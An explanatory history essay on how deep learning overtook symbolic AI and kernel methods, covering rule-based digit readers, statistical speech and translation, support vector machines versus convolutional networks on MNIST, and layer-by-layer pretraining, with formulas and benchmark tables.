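# How deep learning overtook symbolic AI and kernel methods, and what the case shows about sudden changes of paradigm

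## The rival approaches, and what it means for one to overtake another

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. These networks are programs built from simple connected units, and a computer adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit a set of examples. Between about 2006 and 2015, deep learning went from a marginal approach within artificial intelligence (AI) to the dominant one, displacing two established rivals, symbolic AI and kernel methods. Symbolic AI builds programs from explicit symbols and rules that people write. Kernel methods classify a new case by measuring how similar it is to stored cases, and in the early 2000s they had the tidier mathematics. The episode matters for AI forecasting because it is the field's most recent change of paradigm, and it can be cited both by people who expect sudden leaps in AI and by people who expect steady trends.

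*Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by the leading neural network researchers Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, divides the field into two paradigms. The logic-inspired paradigm takes the essence of intelligence to be step-by-step reasoning, and the brain-inspired paradigm takes it to be learning from data. The logician Jeremy Avigad, whose own side lost ground, quotes this division with approval in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025). The division is fair, but it leaves out kernel methods, which learn from data but were not modelled on the brain. A better division is between symbolic AI and statistical learning, which means fitting a model to data instead of writing rules. Statistical learning includes both kernel methods and neural networks. Neural networks therefore had to overtake both symbolic AI and kernel methods, and they did so at different times.

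Researchers applied all the rival approaches to reading handwritten digits, a task that post offices and banks would pay to automate. A scanner turns the digit into a grid of numbers, one for the darkness of each point (pixel). A grid of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 numbers, and the program must produce a label from 0 to 9 from them.

### Rules written by people

Symbolic AI took a different form in each field. As Avigad describes it, building an expert system meant encoding a specialist's knowledge in rules, processing language meant writing grammars, and computer vision meant writing procedures to find edges and corners and then assembling a symbolic description of the object.

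*Method and apparatus for handwritten character recognition*, a 1991 patent by Kuan, Hull and Srihari, describes a program that recognizes digits by applying rules to their strokes. The United States Postal Service supported the work. The program first turns every pixel black or white. It then scans the image row by row, estimates the width of the pen stroke, breaks the digit into vertical and horizontal strokes, and looks for a rule that fits. One rule for "0" covers the number of strokes, which ends touch, and the ratio of the strokes' heights. Some pairs of digits have the same stroke structure, so the inventors used measurements to tell them apart. For example, a certain kind of "6" and a certain kind of "0" differ only in the relative length of two strokes on the left. The strictest rules accept a "6" when the ratio of these lengths is above 1.2 and a "0" when it is below 0.6. If the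 ratio falls between these values, the program passes the digit on to a looser set of rules.

The program recognised 86.8% of 8,129 digits. Rule-based readers could do much better on tidier material. Mong and Suen (1983), in *Computer Recognition of Handprinted Characters Based on Syntactic and Semantic Analysis*, described digits by their loops and cavities and reported 99.15% recognition on 6,000 numerals, with only 0.05% misread. But only 30 people wrote those numerals, which limited the variation in the sample. Rules were also laborious to extend. Kuan and colleagues built theirs by studying many samples and sorting them into types, and they chose thresholds with the help of psychological experiments. Loosening a rule to accept an unusual "6" risked accepting someone's "0" as a "6" too.

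### Kernel methods: comparison with stored examples

By the 1990s most working systems were hybrids. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the usual design, in which experts write a program to extract hand-designed features, such as stroke directions or loop counts, and a general-purpose learner then finds the boundary between the classes. Accuracy depended largely on the quality of the features, which engineers had to redesign for each new problem.

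A kernel method is one kind of learner that can fill the second role, or work directly on the pixels. It predicts with the formula

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Here x is the new image, the xᵢ are the training images, and k, the kernel, is a fixed function that measures how similar two images are. The method learns the numbers αᵢ. In the simplest case, to decide whether x is a 7, the stored 7s get positive α and the other digits negative α. Each stored image's contribution to the sum then depends on its similarity to x, and a positive total means "7". (Many versions add a constant to the sum.) A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. The designer picks the width s. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine (SVM), chooses the α that separate the classes by the widest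 possible margin. Most of the α are then zero, and the few training images with nonzero α are called "support vectors".

Two mathematical results made this attractive. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains the first, the kernel trick, in which a suitable k equals the dot product of two long lists of features that the computer never has to write out. For example, squaring the ordinary dot product of two 784-pixel images gives the same result as computing all 614,656 products of pairs of pixels in each image and taking the dot product of those two lists, but with far less computation. The second, the representer theorem, concerns the search through a kernel's whole space of functions, which may have infinitely many dimensions, for the one that best balances fit to the data against a penalty on complexity. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states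 that any best function has exactly the form of the sum above, so the search reduces to finding one number per training example. For the usual measures of error the search is also convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

### Neural networks: features learned from the data

The simplest useful neural network has two layers of weights:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

W₁ is a table of weights with one row per "hidden unit". Each row has 784 weights, one per pixel. The unit multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ then compresses that sum into a limited range. W₂ is a second table, which combines the outputs of the hidden units into ten scores, one per digit. Without σ, the two tables would be equivalent to a single table, and the network could only weigh each pixel separately.

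Each row of W₁ acts as a feature, a pattern whose presence a hidden unit measures. Training changes both W₁ and W₂, so the network learns which features to measure and how much weight to give each one. In the kernel formula, the designer fixes k before training, and training sets only the coefficients α. If a small region at the lower left separates a "6" from a "0", training can turn a hidden unit into a detector for that region, while a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels still weights those pixels the same as all the others.

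Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, call kernels of this sort little more than template matchers. For example, a capital U and a capital O in the same place share many pixels, and a U shifted slightly sideways has fewer pixels in common with the original U than with the O. A learner that relies on pixel similarity therefore needs a stored U for each combination of position, slant and stroke width, and the number of templates can grow exponentially with the number of ways a letter can vary. Researchers can design a kernel that ignores shifts, but then they are designing features by hand again.

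Later theory supports the argument, but only for networks whose hidden features change during training. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, proved that on one simple artificial task a two-layer network with a few hidden units comes close to the best possible accuracy, while kernel methods with a comparable amount of data do not. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) shows similarly that a model whose features are fixed before it sees the data may need exponentially many of them to match a network. The two families still overlap, because a network with an unlimited number of hidden units and a penalty on its output weights becomes a kernel machine, as Bengio and LeCun point out.

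Backpropagation is used to adjust the weights, which start at random values. For each training image, the computer runs the network forward and measures its error as a single number, the loss E. It then needs to know, for every weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower E. This is easy for W₂ because the error can be measured directly at the output. It is harder for W₁ because nobody has specified what a hidden unit should have produced. Using the chain rule, the computer multiplies the error at each output by the weight linking the hidden unit to that output, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of σ at that unit. This gives the rate at which E changes with the unit's input, and multiplying it by a pixel's value gives the derivative for the corresponding entry of W₁. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce E, using w ← w − ε ∂E/∂w, where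 ε is the step size. In a deeper network, it repeats the derivative calculation layer by layer from the output back to the input.

The steps are not guaranteed to end at the best weights, whereas SVM training is guaranteed to find them. In practice the steps usually led to good weights, which LeCun and colleagues admitted was "somewhat of a theoretical mystery".

Convolution builds into the network the knowledge that a pattern worth detecting in one part of a picture is worth detecting everywhere. In LeNet-5, the digit reader of LeCun and colleagues, each first-layer unit receives only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and a whole sheet of these units shares the same 25 weights, which in effect slides one small learned filter across the image. The first layer has six filters, with 122,304 connections but only 156 adjustable numbers. If the digit moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. The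 next layer averages neighbouring responses, because the exact position of a feature matters little. The end of a horizontal stroke at upper left, a corner at upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down make a 7 even if their exact positions vary. Kuan and colleagues might have written that description as a rule, whereas LeNet-5 learns the filters that detect such features through backpropagation.

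LeCun and colleagues compared the learners on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits that they assembled for the purpose.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (weighs each pixel separately) | 12% |
| Two-layer network, 1,000 hidden units | 4.5% |
| SVM, standard version | 1.4% |
| SVM, best variant | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 with extra, artificially distorted training digits | 0.8% |
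| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, also with distorted digits | 0.7% |

In the last row, convolutional networks outperform everything else, as the paper's summary claims, but by about ten images in 10,000, with a stated uncertainty of about the same size. The comparison between the standard SVM and the plain two-layer network is more informative, because neither is designed around the fact that its input is a picture. As LeCun and colleagues remark, the SVM would do just as well if someone shuffled the pixels in a fixed order. The SVM, whose features are fixed, made less than a third as many errors as the network, which learned its features. Learning features worked well on this task once convolution constrained the kind of features the network could learn. The networks did need far less computation. The standard SVM took about 14 million multiplications and additions per digit,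 some 35 times as many as LeNet-5. Given these figures, a researcher in 1998 could reasonably have chosen either approach.

### Three kinds of overtake

When one approach "overtakes" another, it can mean that it scored better on a shared test, that researchers turned their attention to it, or that companies put it into products. These events can happen years apart and in any order.

By 1998 the NCR Corporation was selling check readers built around LeNet-5, a neural network for reading digits, and they were reading millions of checks for American banks. Yet nearly a decade later Bengio and LeCun wrote that deep architectures still rarely appeared in the machine-learning literature, because networks with more than two or three layers were so hard to train. Over roughly the same years kernel methods had become, in the words of Hofmann and colleagues, "rather popular".

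Bengio, LeCun and Hinton date deep learning's first, slight win on a standard speech-recognition benchmark to 2009, and Google's production version for voice search to 2012. Also in 2012, a deep network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest. The three write that vision researchers then rapidly abandoned their hand-engineered methods.

Even the order in which fields switched to deep learning depends on how the switch is measured. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists computer vision as the first of five fields where deep learning became dominant and speech as the last, although deep learning won on the speech benchmark three years before it won the image contest. Both can be true, because a narrow win on one benchmark doesn't amount to dominance.

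Research attention is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 106,278 publications with search terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 with terms such as "expert system" and "logic programming". They then traced the ratio of cited works between the two sets over time. This is a sensible way to compare neural networks with symbolic AI, but it cannot show when neural networks passed kernel methods, the contest still open in 2006, because neither list of search terms includes support vector machines.

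For each kind of overtake, we can ask how abrupt it was compared with the trend before it, how long established researchers and companies took to adopt the winner, and whether computing power or ideas decided the outcome. Leech and colleagues consider cheaper computing an incomplete explanation for deep learning's success, even though backpropagation and convolution were both in use by the end of the 1980s and the cost of the relevant computation has fallen by a factor of trillions since the 1960s. They add a long list of training tricks and of mistaken beliefs that researchers first had to give up.

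## 1987 to 2005: symbolic AI gives way to statistics, and neural networks to kernel methods

Symbolic AI lost much of its ground before deep learning had a name. During the 1980s and 1990s, statistical learning replaced hand-written rules in speech recognition, translation research and much of computer vision, and neural networks played little part in most of that change. Neural networks revived in the same years, and banks bought products that used them, but machine-learning researchers then dropped them for kernel methods. The methods that deep learning competed with in 2006 were therefore already statistical.

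### The market for expert systems

In the 1980s companies bought symbolic AI mainly as expert systems. These systems stored knowledge as a long list of rules, such as "if the patient has a fever, look for an infection", and a separate program, the inference engine, determined which rule to apply and when (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018, *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of *Neurons spike back*). MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had 600 rules. XCON helped customers of the computer maker DEC configure their machines, DELTA found faults in locomotives, and PROSPECTOR looked for mineral deposits. Large companies set up AI teams, and startups such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp grew exceptionally fast.

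Then the market collapsed and the startups went bankrupt, partly because they sold expert systems together with a specialised and very expensive workstation, the Lisp machine, just as cheap personal computers were taking off. The systems had also become extremely complex, while their performance stayed narrow. According to *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM on the history of the field, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and didn't reach its low until around 1999. Universities changed more slowly. They kept their courses and professors, but grants became harder to win.

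Expert systems failed because they cost too much and delivered too little, not because a better technique displaced them. After the crash, companies kept using explicit rules to automate decisions, under the name "business logic", and rules became central to network security. Symbolic methods also remained the leading approach in games and theorem proving for much longer. Statistical learning took over tasks whose input is sound, images or ordinary text, where, as Cardon and colleagues note, expert systems had produced hardly any results.

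### Speech and translation by counting words

In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs put a strong emphasis on knowledge. Teachers of the subject explained why with a favourite pair of sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To identify "flies" as a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, a program needs the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Speech recognition seemed to need the same knowledge, because individual sounds are so ambiguous that a listener relies on the sense of the sentence to pick out the words. On this view, people would have to write down a large part of what they know before they could build a good speech recogniser.

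At IBM, a group under Fred Jelinek got round the problem in the 1970s by treating recognition as a question of probability. Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that a person saying W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all, which IBM estimated by counting how often each word follows the words before it in a large body of text. A recogniser built this way rates "fruit flies" as more probable than "fruit flights" because the first pair appears more often in the text, and it uses no information about what a fruit fly is. The mathematical core was a hidden Markov model, which treats the sound as the observable output of a hidden sequence of states, with a probability for each step from one state to the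 next and for each sound that a state can produce.

Counting takes a lot of text, which was hard to find in machine-readable form. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, transcribed while it was defending itself against an antitrust case. Jelinek joked that the group's system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

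In 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published a translation method built on the same product. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the largest P(e) × P(f | e). The first factor again came from counts of English text. For the second they used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word, so the program began by treating all the pairings within a pair of sentences as equally likely. It then counted how often each pairing occurred, revised the probabilities and counted again. After enough rounds it paired "loi" with "law", because the two words kept appearing in matching sentences.

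Brown and colleagues at IBM knew that the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, was crude. In a 1992 paper quoted in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (2024), they wrote that it "seems almost moronic" as linguistics. They expected linguists to beat it soon, and published a standard test in the hope of provoking them to try.

Statistical methods overtook hand-written rules gradually. By about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM, they had displaced rules from mainstream research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a product from veterans of the speech teams at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University, gave usable transcription of continuous speech on a home computer. This came some fifteen years after IBM's working system, partly because processors and storage first had to become cheaper.

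Other parts of AI took up probability without giving up hand-built knowledge. In a Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, each node stands for a proposition and the links carry probabilities, so new evidence about one proposition changes the probabilities of others. LeCun pointed out in an interview with Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, that the early versions involved no learning, and people had to build the networks more or less by hand. Machine-learning researchers later worked out how to train Bayesian networks.

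Computer vision also continued to rely partly on human design. LeCun recalled that in the early 1980s the fashion was to turn an image into a string of symbols and check whether the string obeyed a grammar, an approach he calls to some extent "a giant failure". The stroke rules of Kuan and colleagues closely resemble it. By the 1990s trained classifiers made the final decision, but people still chose what to measure until deep learning took over that step too.

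### Dating the change from citations

Cardon and colleagues drew a citation curve, scaled to the size of the Web of Science database, in which symbolic AI dominates from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Connectionism, the older name for neural-network research, is clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

They also mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers mentioning "artificial intelligence", linking those who often appeared in the same reference lists. A clustering program split the map into two camps, with symbolic AI in one and the two rival statistical approaches, neural networks and kernel methods, in the other. Vapnik, the inventor of the support vector machine, was grouped with Hinton and LeCun.

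That date is hard to reconcile with the same article's account, drawn from interviews with three French computer scientists, of 1995 to 2007 as the worst years for neural networks, when institutional support was rare and conferences rejected papers. One explanation is that the curve compares neural networks only with symbolic AI, which was collapsing, and leaves out kernel methods. The curve must also place each cited work in the year it appeared, because it shows connectionism leading in the 1940s, before anyone had coined "perceptron" or the other search terms. Since the collection runs to February 2018, papers from the deep-learning boom that cite a classic of the 1990s raise the figure for the 1990s. The study is good evidence that symbolic AI's lead ended in the early 1990s, but not that neural networks were thriving at the time.

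### Neural networks in the post office and the bank

Neural networks thrived for a few years. Even Seymour Papert, who with Marvin Minsky had written the 1969 book that did most to discredit them, conceded in The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* that they had supplanted AI as the favourite of computational science. The book had shown that a network with a single layer of learned weights cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "one or the other but not both". Extra layers remove this limit, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed convincingly that backpropagation could train networks that have them.

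LeCun arrived at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in October 1988 with the program for a convolutional network already written. The group there, under Larry Jackel, had a collection of handwritten zip-code digits. LeCun told Mitchell that it held some 7,000 samples, which was considered huge at the time. Within two months the network had beaten every result others had obtained on those digits, and a paper followed in 1989. AT&T's development groups then approached the researchers, and together they built products to read zip codes, faxed forms and the amounts on checks.

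A check amount is harder to read than a single digit because it is often unclear where one character ends and the next begins. The Bell Labs system proposed many ways of dividing the amount into characters, had the network score each piece, and searched for the sequence with the best total score. The team also found a way to train the whole system using only the correct amount, without anyone marking the divisions by hand. After field trials, NCR built the technology into its commercial check readers in 1996.

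AT&T broke itself up that same year. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had built the character readers went to a new company, Lucent, and NCR left with the check-reading business and the patents on convolutional networks. According to LeCun, nobody at NCR had any idea what a convolutional network was. LeCun moved on to compressing scanned documents and did not return to neural networks until 2002. One of the strongest teams had left the field just as its product reached the market, because of a corporate reorganisation and not because of the accuracy of its networks.

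### What made support vector machines attractive

The support-vector machine (SVM), a kernel method that became a rival to neural networks, came from the same lab as they did. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates its beginnings to 1989, when she tested neural networks against older kernel methods in Paris. She then joined Jackel's group, where the SVM took shape in 1991 after her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to program one of Vapnik's algorithms and Guyon contributed the kernel trick. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to data that no boundary can separate without errors, and most data is of this kind.

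To train an SVM on two classes, give each training example a label yᵢ of +1 or −1 and choose the coefficients αᵢ in the kernel formula f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) that maximise

Σ yᵢαᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), with 0 ≤ yᵢαᵢ ≤ C

The first sum favours letting examples pull the boundary, each towards its own side. The double sum gets larger as the margin between the classes gets narrower, so subtracting it favours a wide margin. (Versions with an added constant also require the αᵢ to sum to zero.) The number C limits the pull of any one example, so a low C prevents a few badly written or mislabelled digits from determining where the boundary goes.

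Because the problem is convex, this expression has the shape of a single smooth hill, so two laboratories with the same data and settings end up with the same classifier. The user has to choose the kernel, its width s and the cap C, and can try a grid of values. The designer of a neural network in this period had many more choices to make, including the number of layers and units, the random starting weights, the step size and when to stop training. The literature also recommended refinements to training, such as momentum and weight decay.

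SVMs also had a theory of how well they would do on new examples. Suppose that the training examples, in the kernel's space of features, all lie within a distance R of the origin, and that the boundary clears every one of them by at least γ. Then the expected error on a new example is at most about

R² / (γ² n)

where n is the number of training examples. If R is ten times γ, 60,000 examples bring the bound down to about 0.2%. The number of features does not appear, which is why an SVM can work in a space of enormous dimension without merely memorising its data. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had proved a bound for the perceptron, the one-layer network of the 1950s, long before, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. Nobody had anything as useful for networks with several layers.

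A pioneer of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that for years the supporters of SVMs had a single objection to every paper on neural networks: "It's not convex". The objection has some force. SVM training is guaranteed to find the best coefficients, so when an SVM performs badly, the engineer knows that the kernel or the data must be at fault, whereas a network might perform badly because of its design, the data, the starting weights or a bug. LeCun replies, in the interview with Mitchell, that it is "completely wrong methodologically" to prefer a tool because its theory is easier when another tool works better. This guarantee also applies only to the best classifier that a fixed kernel allows, which can still be poor if the kernel measures the wrong things.

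The double sum in an SVM compares every training example with every other, so n examples produce a table of n² entries, called the kernel matrix. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, that is 3.6 billion entries, or about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. For 1.2 million images, the size of the collection on which AlexNet later won, it is 1.44 trillion entries, or nearly six terabytes. Symmetry halves these figures, and practical programs computed entries as they needed them instead of storing the table. Researchers later found approximations that reduce the work further. But twenty times as much data still means 400 times as many comparisons, while one training pass of a network takes only twenty times as long. In the 1990s this rarely mattered, because a typical data set had only a few thousand examples.

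### Were SVMs more accurate?

Neural network and kernel researchers both kept publishing results on the MNIST digits, so the two approaches can be compared there. In 1998 the standard SVM had a large lead over the plain two-layer network, but the lead did not last. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reported a 1.6% error rate for much the same kind of network, trained at Microsoft, against the SVM's 1.4%. The difference is 20 images in 10,000, about what chance could produce, and Simard and colleagues had kept back a sixth of the training digits for tuning.

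The researchers offer two possible explanations for the plain network's improvement over its 1998 result, neither of which involves a new kind of network. Computers had become about 30 times faster in eight years, so they could run through the training digits hundreds of times. They also measured the network's error by the probability it gave to the correct digit (cross-entropy) instead of by squared differences, and found that this made training faster. The plain network had therefore probably been undertrained in 1998. A researcher who concluded from the 1998 figures that fixed features beat learned ones would have blamed the method for a limit of the hardware.

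The table lists these figures alongside those of LeCun and colleagues and a 2002 result by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf, grouped by the artificial training digits each learner received.

| Extra training digits | SVM | Two-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% (1998) | 4.5% (1998), 1.6% (2003) | 0.95% (1998) |
| Simple distortions, such as shifts | 0.8% (1998), 0.6% (2002) | 1.1% (2003) | 0.8%, or 0.7% for three combined (1998); 0.6% (2003) |
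| Elastic distortions | no figure | 0.7% (2003) | 0.4% (2003) |

In the middle row, the best SVM and the best convolutional network perform equally well. The SVM is a "virtual" SVM, which its designers train once, then train again on the support vectors and shifted copies of them. Copying only the support vectors limits the size of the kernel matrix, which would have been a hundred times larger with ten copies of every digit.

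Simard and colleagues invented the elastic distortions in the last row to imitate the small involuntary movements of the hand. Their program gives every pixel a random displacement, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, scales them up and redraws the digit. A network can be trained on as many of these digits as computing time allows. The convolutional network that reached an error rate of 0.4% was simple, with five learned filters in its first layer and 50 in its second, and it did not use momentum, weight decay or the other refinements. It misclassified about 20 fewer test images than the best SVM, roughly twice the difference that chance would explain.

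LeCun's claim that the field abandoned a method that worked better is therefore only partly right. On this task, kernels never clearly beat convolutional networks, and by 2003 a convolutional network held the record. But the margin was small, nobody in this comparison trained an SVM on the elastically distorted digits, and LeCun had designed these networks for reading digits. Against networks with no built-in knowledge of images, SVMs were first better and then about equal. One of the French researchers remembers that LeCun would report a ten-layer network that did as well as the fashionable method, and colleagues would ask what was new about that.

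SVMs were easier to use. The same researcher, who worked in computer vision, guessed that five laboratories in the world could get neural networks to work, and said that others had tried to train them and failed. Platt had devised one of the standard algorithms for training SVMs. In a paper, he, Simard and Steinkraus attributed the slowdown in neural-network research to a belief that training the networks took "arcane black magic", and set out to show that it didn't.

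### Out of fashion

Simard and colleagues also report the best-known sign of how far neural networks had fallen out of favour. They write that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was correlated with rejection, while SVMs, Bayesian networks and variational methods (a family of techniques for approximate probability calculations) were correlated with acceptance. The remark is second-hand and comes without figures, and such a correlation does not prove prejudice, since the best newcomers may already have moved to other topics.

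The expectation of rejection discouraged researchers from working on neural networks. LeCun recalls in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, "I had to twist my students' arms to do work on neural nets", because they feared rejection. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed said that when LeCun visited a French laboratory as a guest professor, nobody wanted to have lunch with him and somebody had to volunteer.

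Some researchers dismissed neural networks even though they knew that the networks were ahead. In a conversation that Liu reproduces, Peter Norvig's interviewer recalls hearing from the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller around 2003 that the state-of-the-art handwriting systems were neural networks, but so ad hoc that "we shouldn't focus on it". Norvig, Google's director of research, had shared the doubt and remembered researchers discussing what to change to handle sample number 347. The worry was fair, because a system tuned to individual examples may owe its score to the tuning. In hindsight, Norvig thought that the results should still have been a sign of a good approach.

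Neural networks stayed in use outside research. Hinton's 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* mentions credit-card fraud detection as a common application during the years when most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation.

Vapnik had expected the products to disappear as well. *Facebook's Quest to Build an Artificial Brain Depends on This Guy* (2014), a profile of LeCun, recounts a wager made in March 1995 between Vapnik and Jackel, who had recruited both Vapnik and LeCun to Bell Labs. There were two bets, and Hinton's lecture gives the terms. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that there wouldn't, but added that if he found the theory himself, he would win anyway. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be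 using such networks any more.

Each man lost the bet that he had proposed. No such theory existed by 2000, and the networks were still in use in 2005. Hinton concludes that both men misjudged what held the networks back, and that the obstacles were practical. In his account, computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Hinton had a stake in the question and was speaking in hindsight, in the year of AlexNet. The two-layer network whose error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.6% on faster machines gives his view some support. But Hinton also lists a cause that faster computers alone would not have fixed. Researchers typically started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers, and the layers nearest the input learned almost nothing.

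## 2006 to 2010: layer-by-layer pretraining and training on graphics processors

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, found a way round the fading error signal. Their method, pretraining, trains each layer separately to model its input, and only afterwards trains the whole network for its task. It revived interest in deep networks, and for a few years most work on them relied on it. Yet by 2010 a plain network running on a graphics processor had set a record without pretraining, and researchers had found simpler cures for the fading signal. (The pretraining of today's language models is a different procedure, in which all the layers learn together to predict text.)

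### One layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh built a digit reader with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. They trained the layers in pairs. In each pair, a restricted Boltzmann machine, every unit in the lower layer connects to every unit in the upper one, and the same weights carry signals in both directions. A hidden unit is either on or off, and it turns on with probability

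P(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the darkness of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between that pixel and hidden unit j, and bⱼ is a learned constant that makes the unit more or less likely to turn on.

For each training image, the computer turns the hidden units on or off at random with these probabilities. It then runs the weights in the other direction to redraw the image from the hidden units alone, and works out the hidden units again from the redrawn image. Finally it changes each weight by

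Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with real images − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with redrawn images)

where ε is the step size and the angle brackets stand for an average over a small batch. If a dark pixel and an active hidden unit coincide more often in the real images than in the redrawn ones, the weight between them rises. The redrawn digits gradually come to resemble real ones, and none of this requires a label.

The full procedure has four steps:

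1. Train the first 500 units to model the pixels, then freeze their weights.
2. Run every training image through those units, treat their outputs as the new data, train the second 500 units on them, and freeze those weights too.
3. Train the top 2,000 units on the outputs of the second layer, together with ten extra units that indicate the correct digit.
4. Unfreeze everything and adjust all the weights together, with the labels, over 300 passes through the training digits.

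For the last step, Hinton and his co-authors used their own algorithm, which alternates between running the network upwards from an image and downwards from the top layer. Later researchers mostly used ordinary backpropagation instead.

The first three steps took a few hours per layer and gave an error rate of 2.49% on the MNIST digits. The fourth lowered it to 1.39%, and further training on the full set of 60,000 digits lowered it to 1.25%, after about a week in total. The best SVM with no built-in knowledge of images had an error rate of 1.4%, or 15 more errors per 10,000 images, and the best plain networks trained by backpropagation had about 1.5%. When Hinton and colleagues left their network running for six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range wider than its lead over the SVM. Models trained on distorted digits still did far better, but the fourth step was too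 slow for Hinton's group to try training on them.

The accuracy was therefore a weak argument for the method. The result mattered because most researchers had believed that nobody could usefully train a network with several fully connected hidden layers. Hinton (2005) had described the result a year earlier, in a paper on how the visual system might learn.

### Why pretraining was supposed to help

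Hinton and colleagues pointed out that labels contain little information. Picking one digit out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so the labels of all 60,000 training digits contain about 200,000 bits, while the network had 1.7 million weights to set. The images contain far more information, and a layer that has to model them can use it.

The other explanation was that backpropagation may get stuck near a poor solution if it starts from random weights, and pretraining might start it near a good one. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) tested this on MNIST with five kinds of network, then repeated the test with only 20 units in the last hidden layer.

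| Network | Test error | Test error with 20 units in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, pretrained as Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Three hidden layers, pretrained as autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Three hidden layers, pretrained one at a time with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Three hidden layers, random start | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| One hidden layer, random start | 1.9% | 5.0% |

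An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, and training one requires only backpropagation. Autoencoders worked nearly as well as Boltzmann machines for pretraining, so the probability theory behind the 2006 method was not essential. When the weights started at random values instead, adding two layers made the network worse, which explains why so many people had given up on deep networks. Bengio and colleagues add that few researchers had reported such failures, because they were negative results.

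In the first test, every network classified its training digits almost perfectly, including the deep one with a random start. This puzzled the researchers, because a network stuck near a poor solution should have made mistakes there too. They suspected that the last layers were memorising the digits without help from the layers below, so they cut the last hidden layer to 20 units to prevent it. The training error of the deep network with a random start then rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while that of the pretrained networks stayed at zero. The researchers took this as clear confirmation. But the test error of the randomly started network did not rise, so trouble in fitting the training digits can explain only part of pretraining's advantage. Three years later, Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, attributed part of the advantage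 to a different effect, that pretraining steers the network towards solutions that work better on new examples.

Pretraining also failed on one task in the 2007 experiments, predicting cotton prices. The original method had an error rate of 45.0%, compared with 43.0% for a network with random starting weights. After Bengio's group adapted the units to continuous inputs and let the labels influence the first layer, the error fell to 31.4%. Modelling the input helps if the input falls into natural groups that match the labels, as digits do, but past prices may not.

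### The case against local kernels

Bengio and LeCun's complaint that kernel methods are template matchers had a mathematical basis. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), by Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux, showed that a learner with a Gaussian kernel may need training examples in proportion to the number of variations in the function it is learning. The proof applies to local kernels, whose similarity score drops to nearly zero for examples that are far apart.

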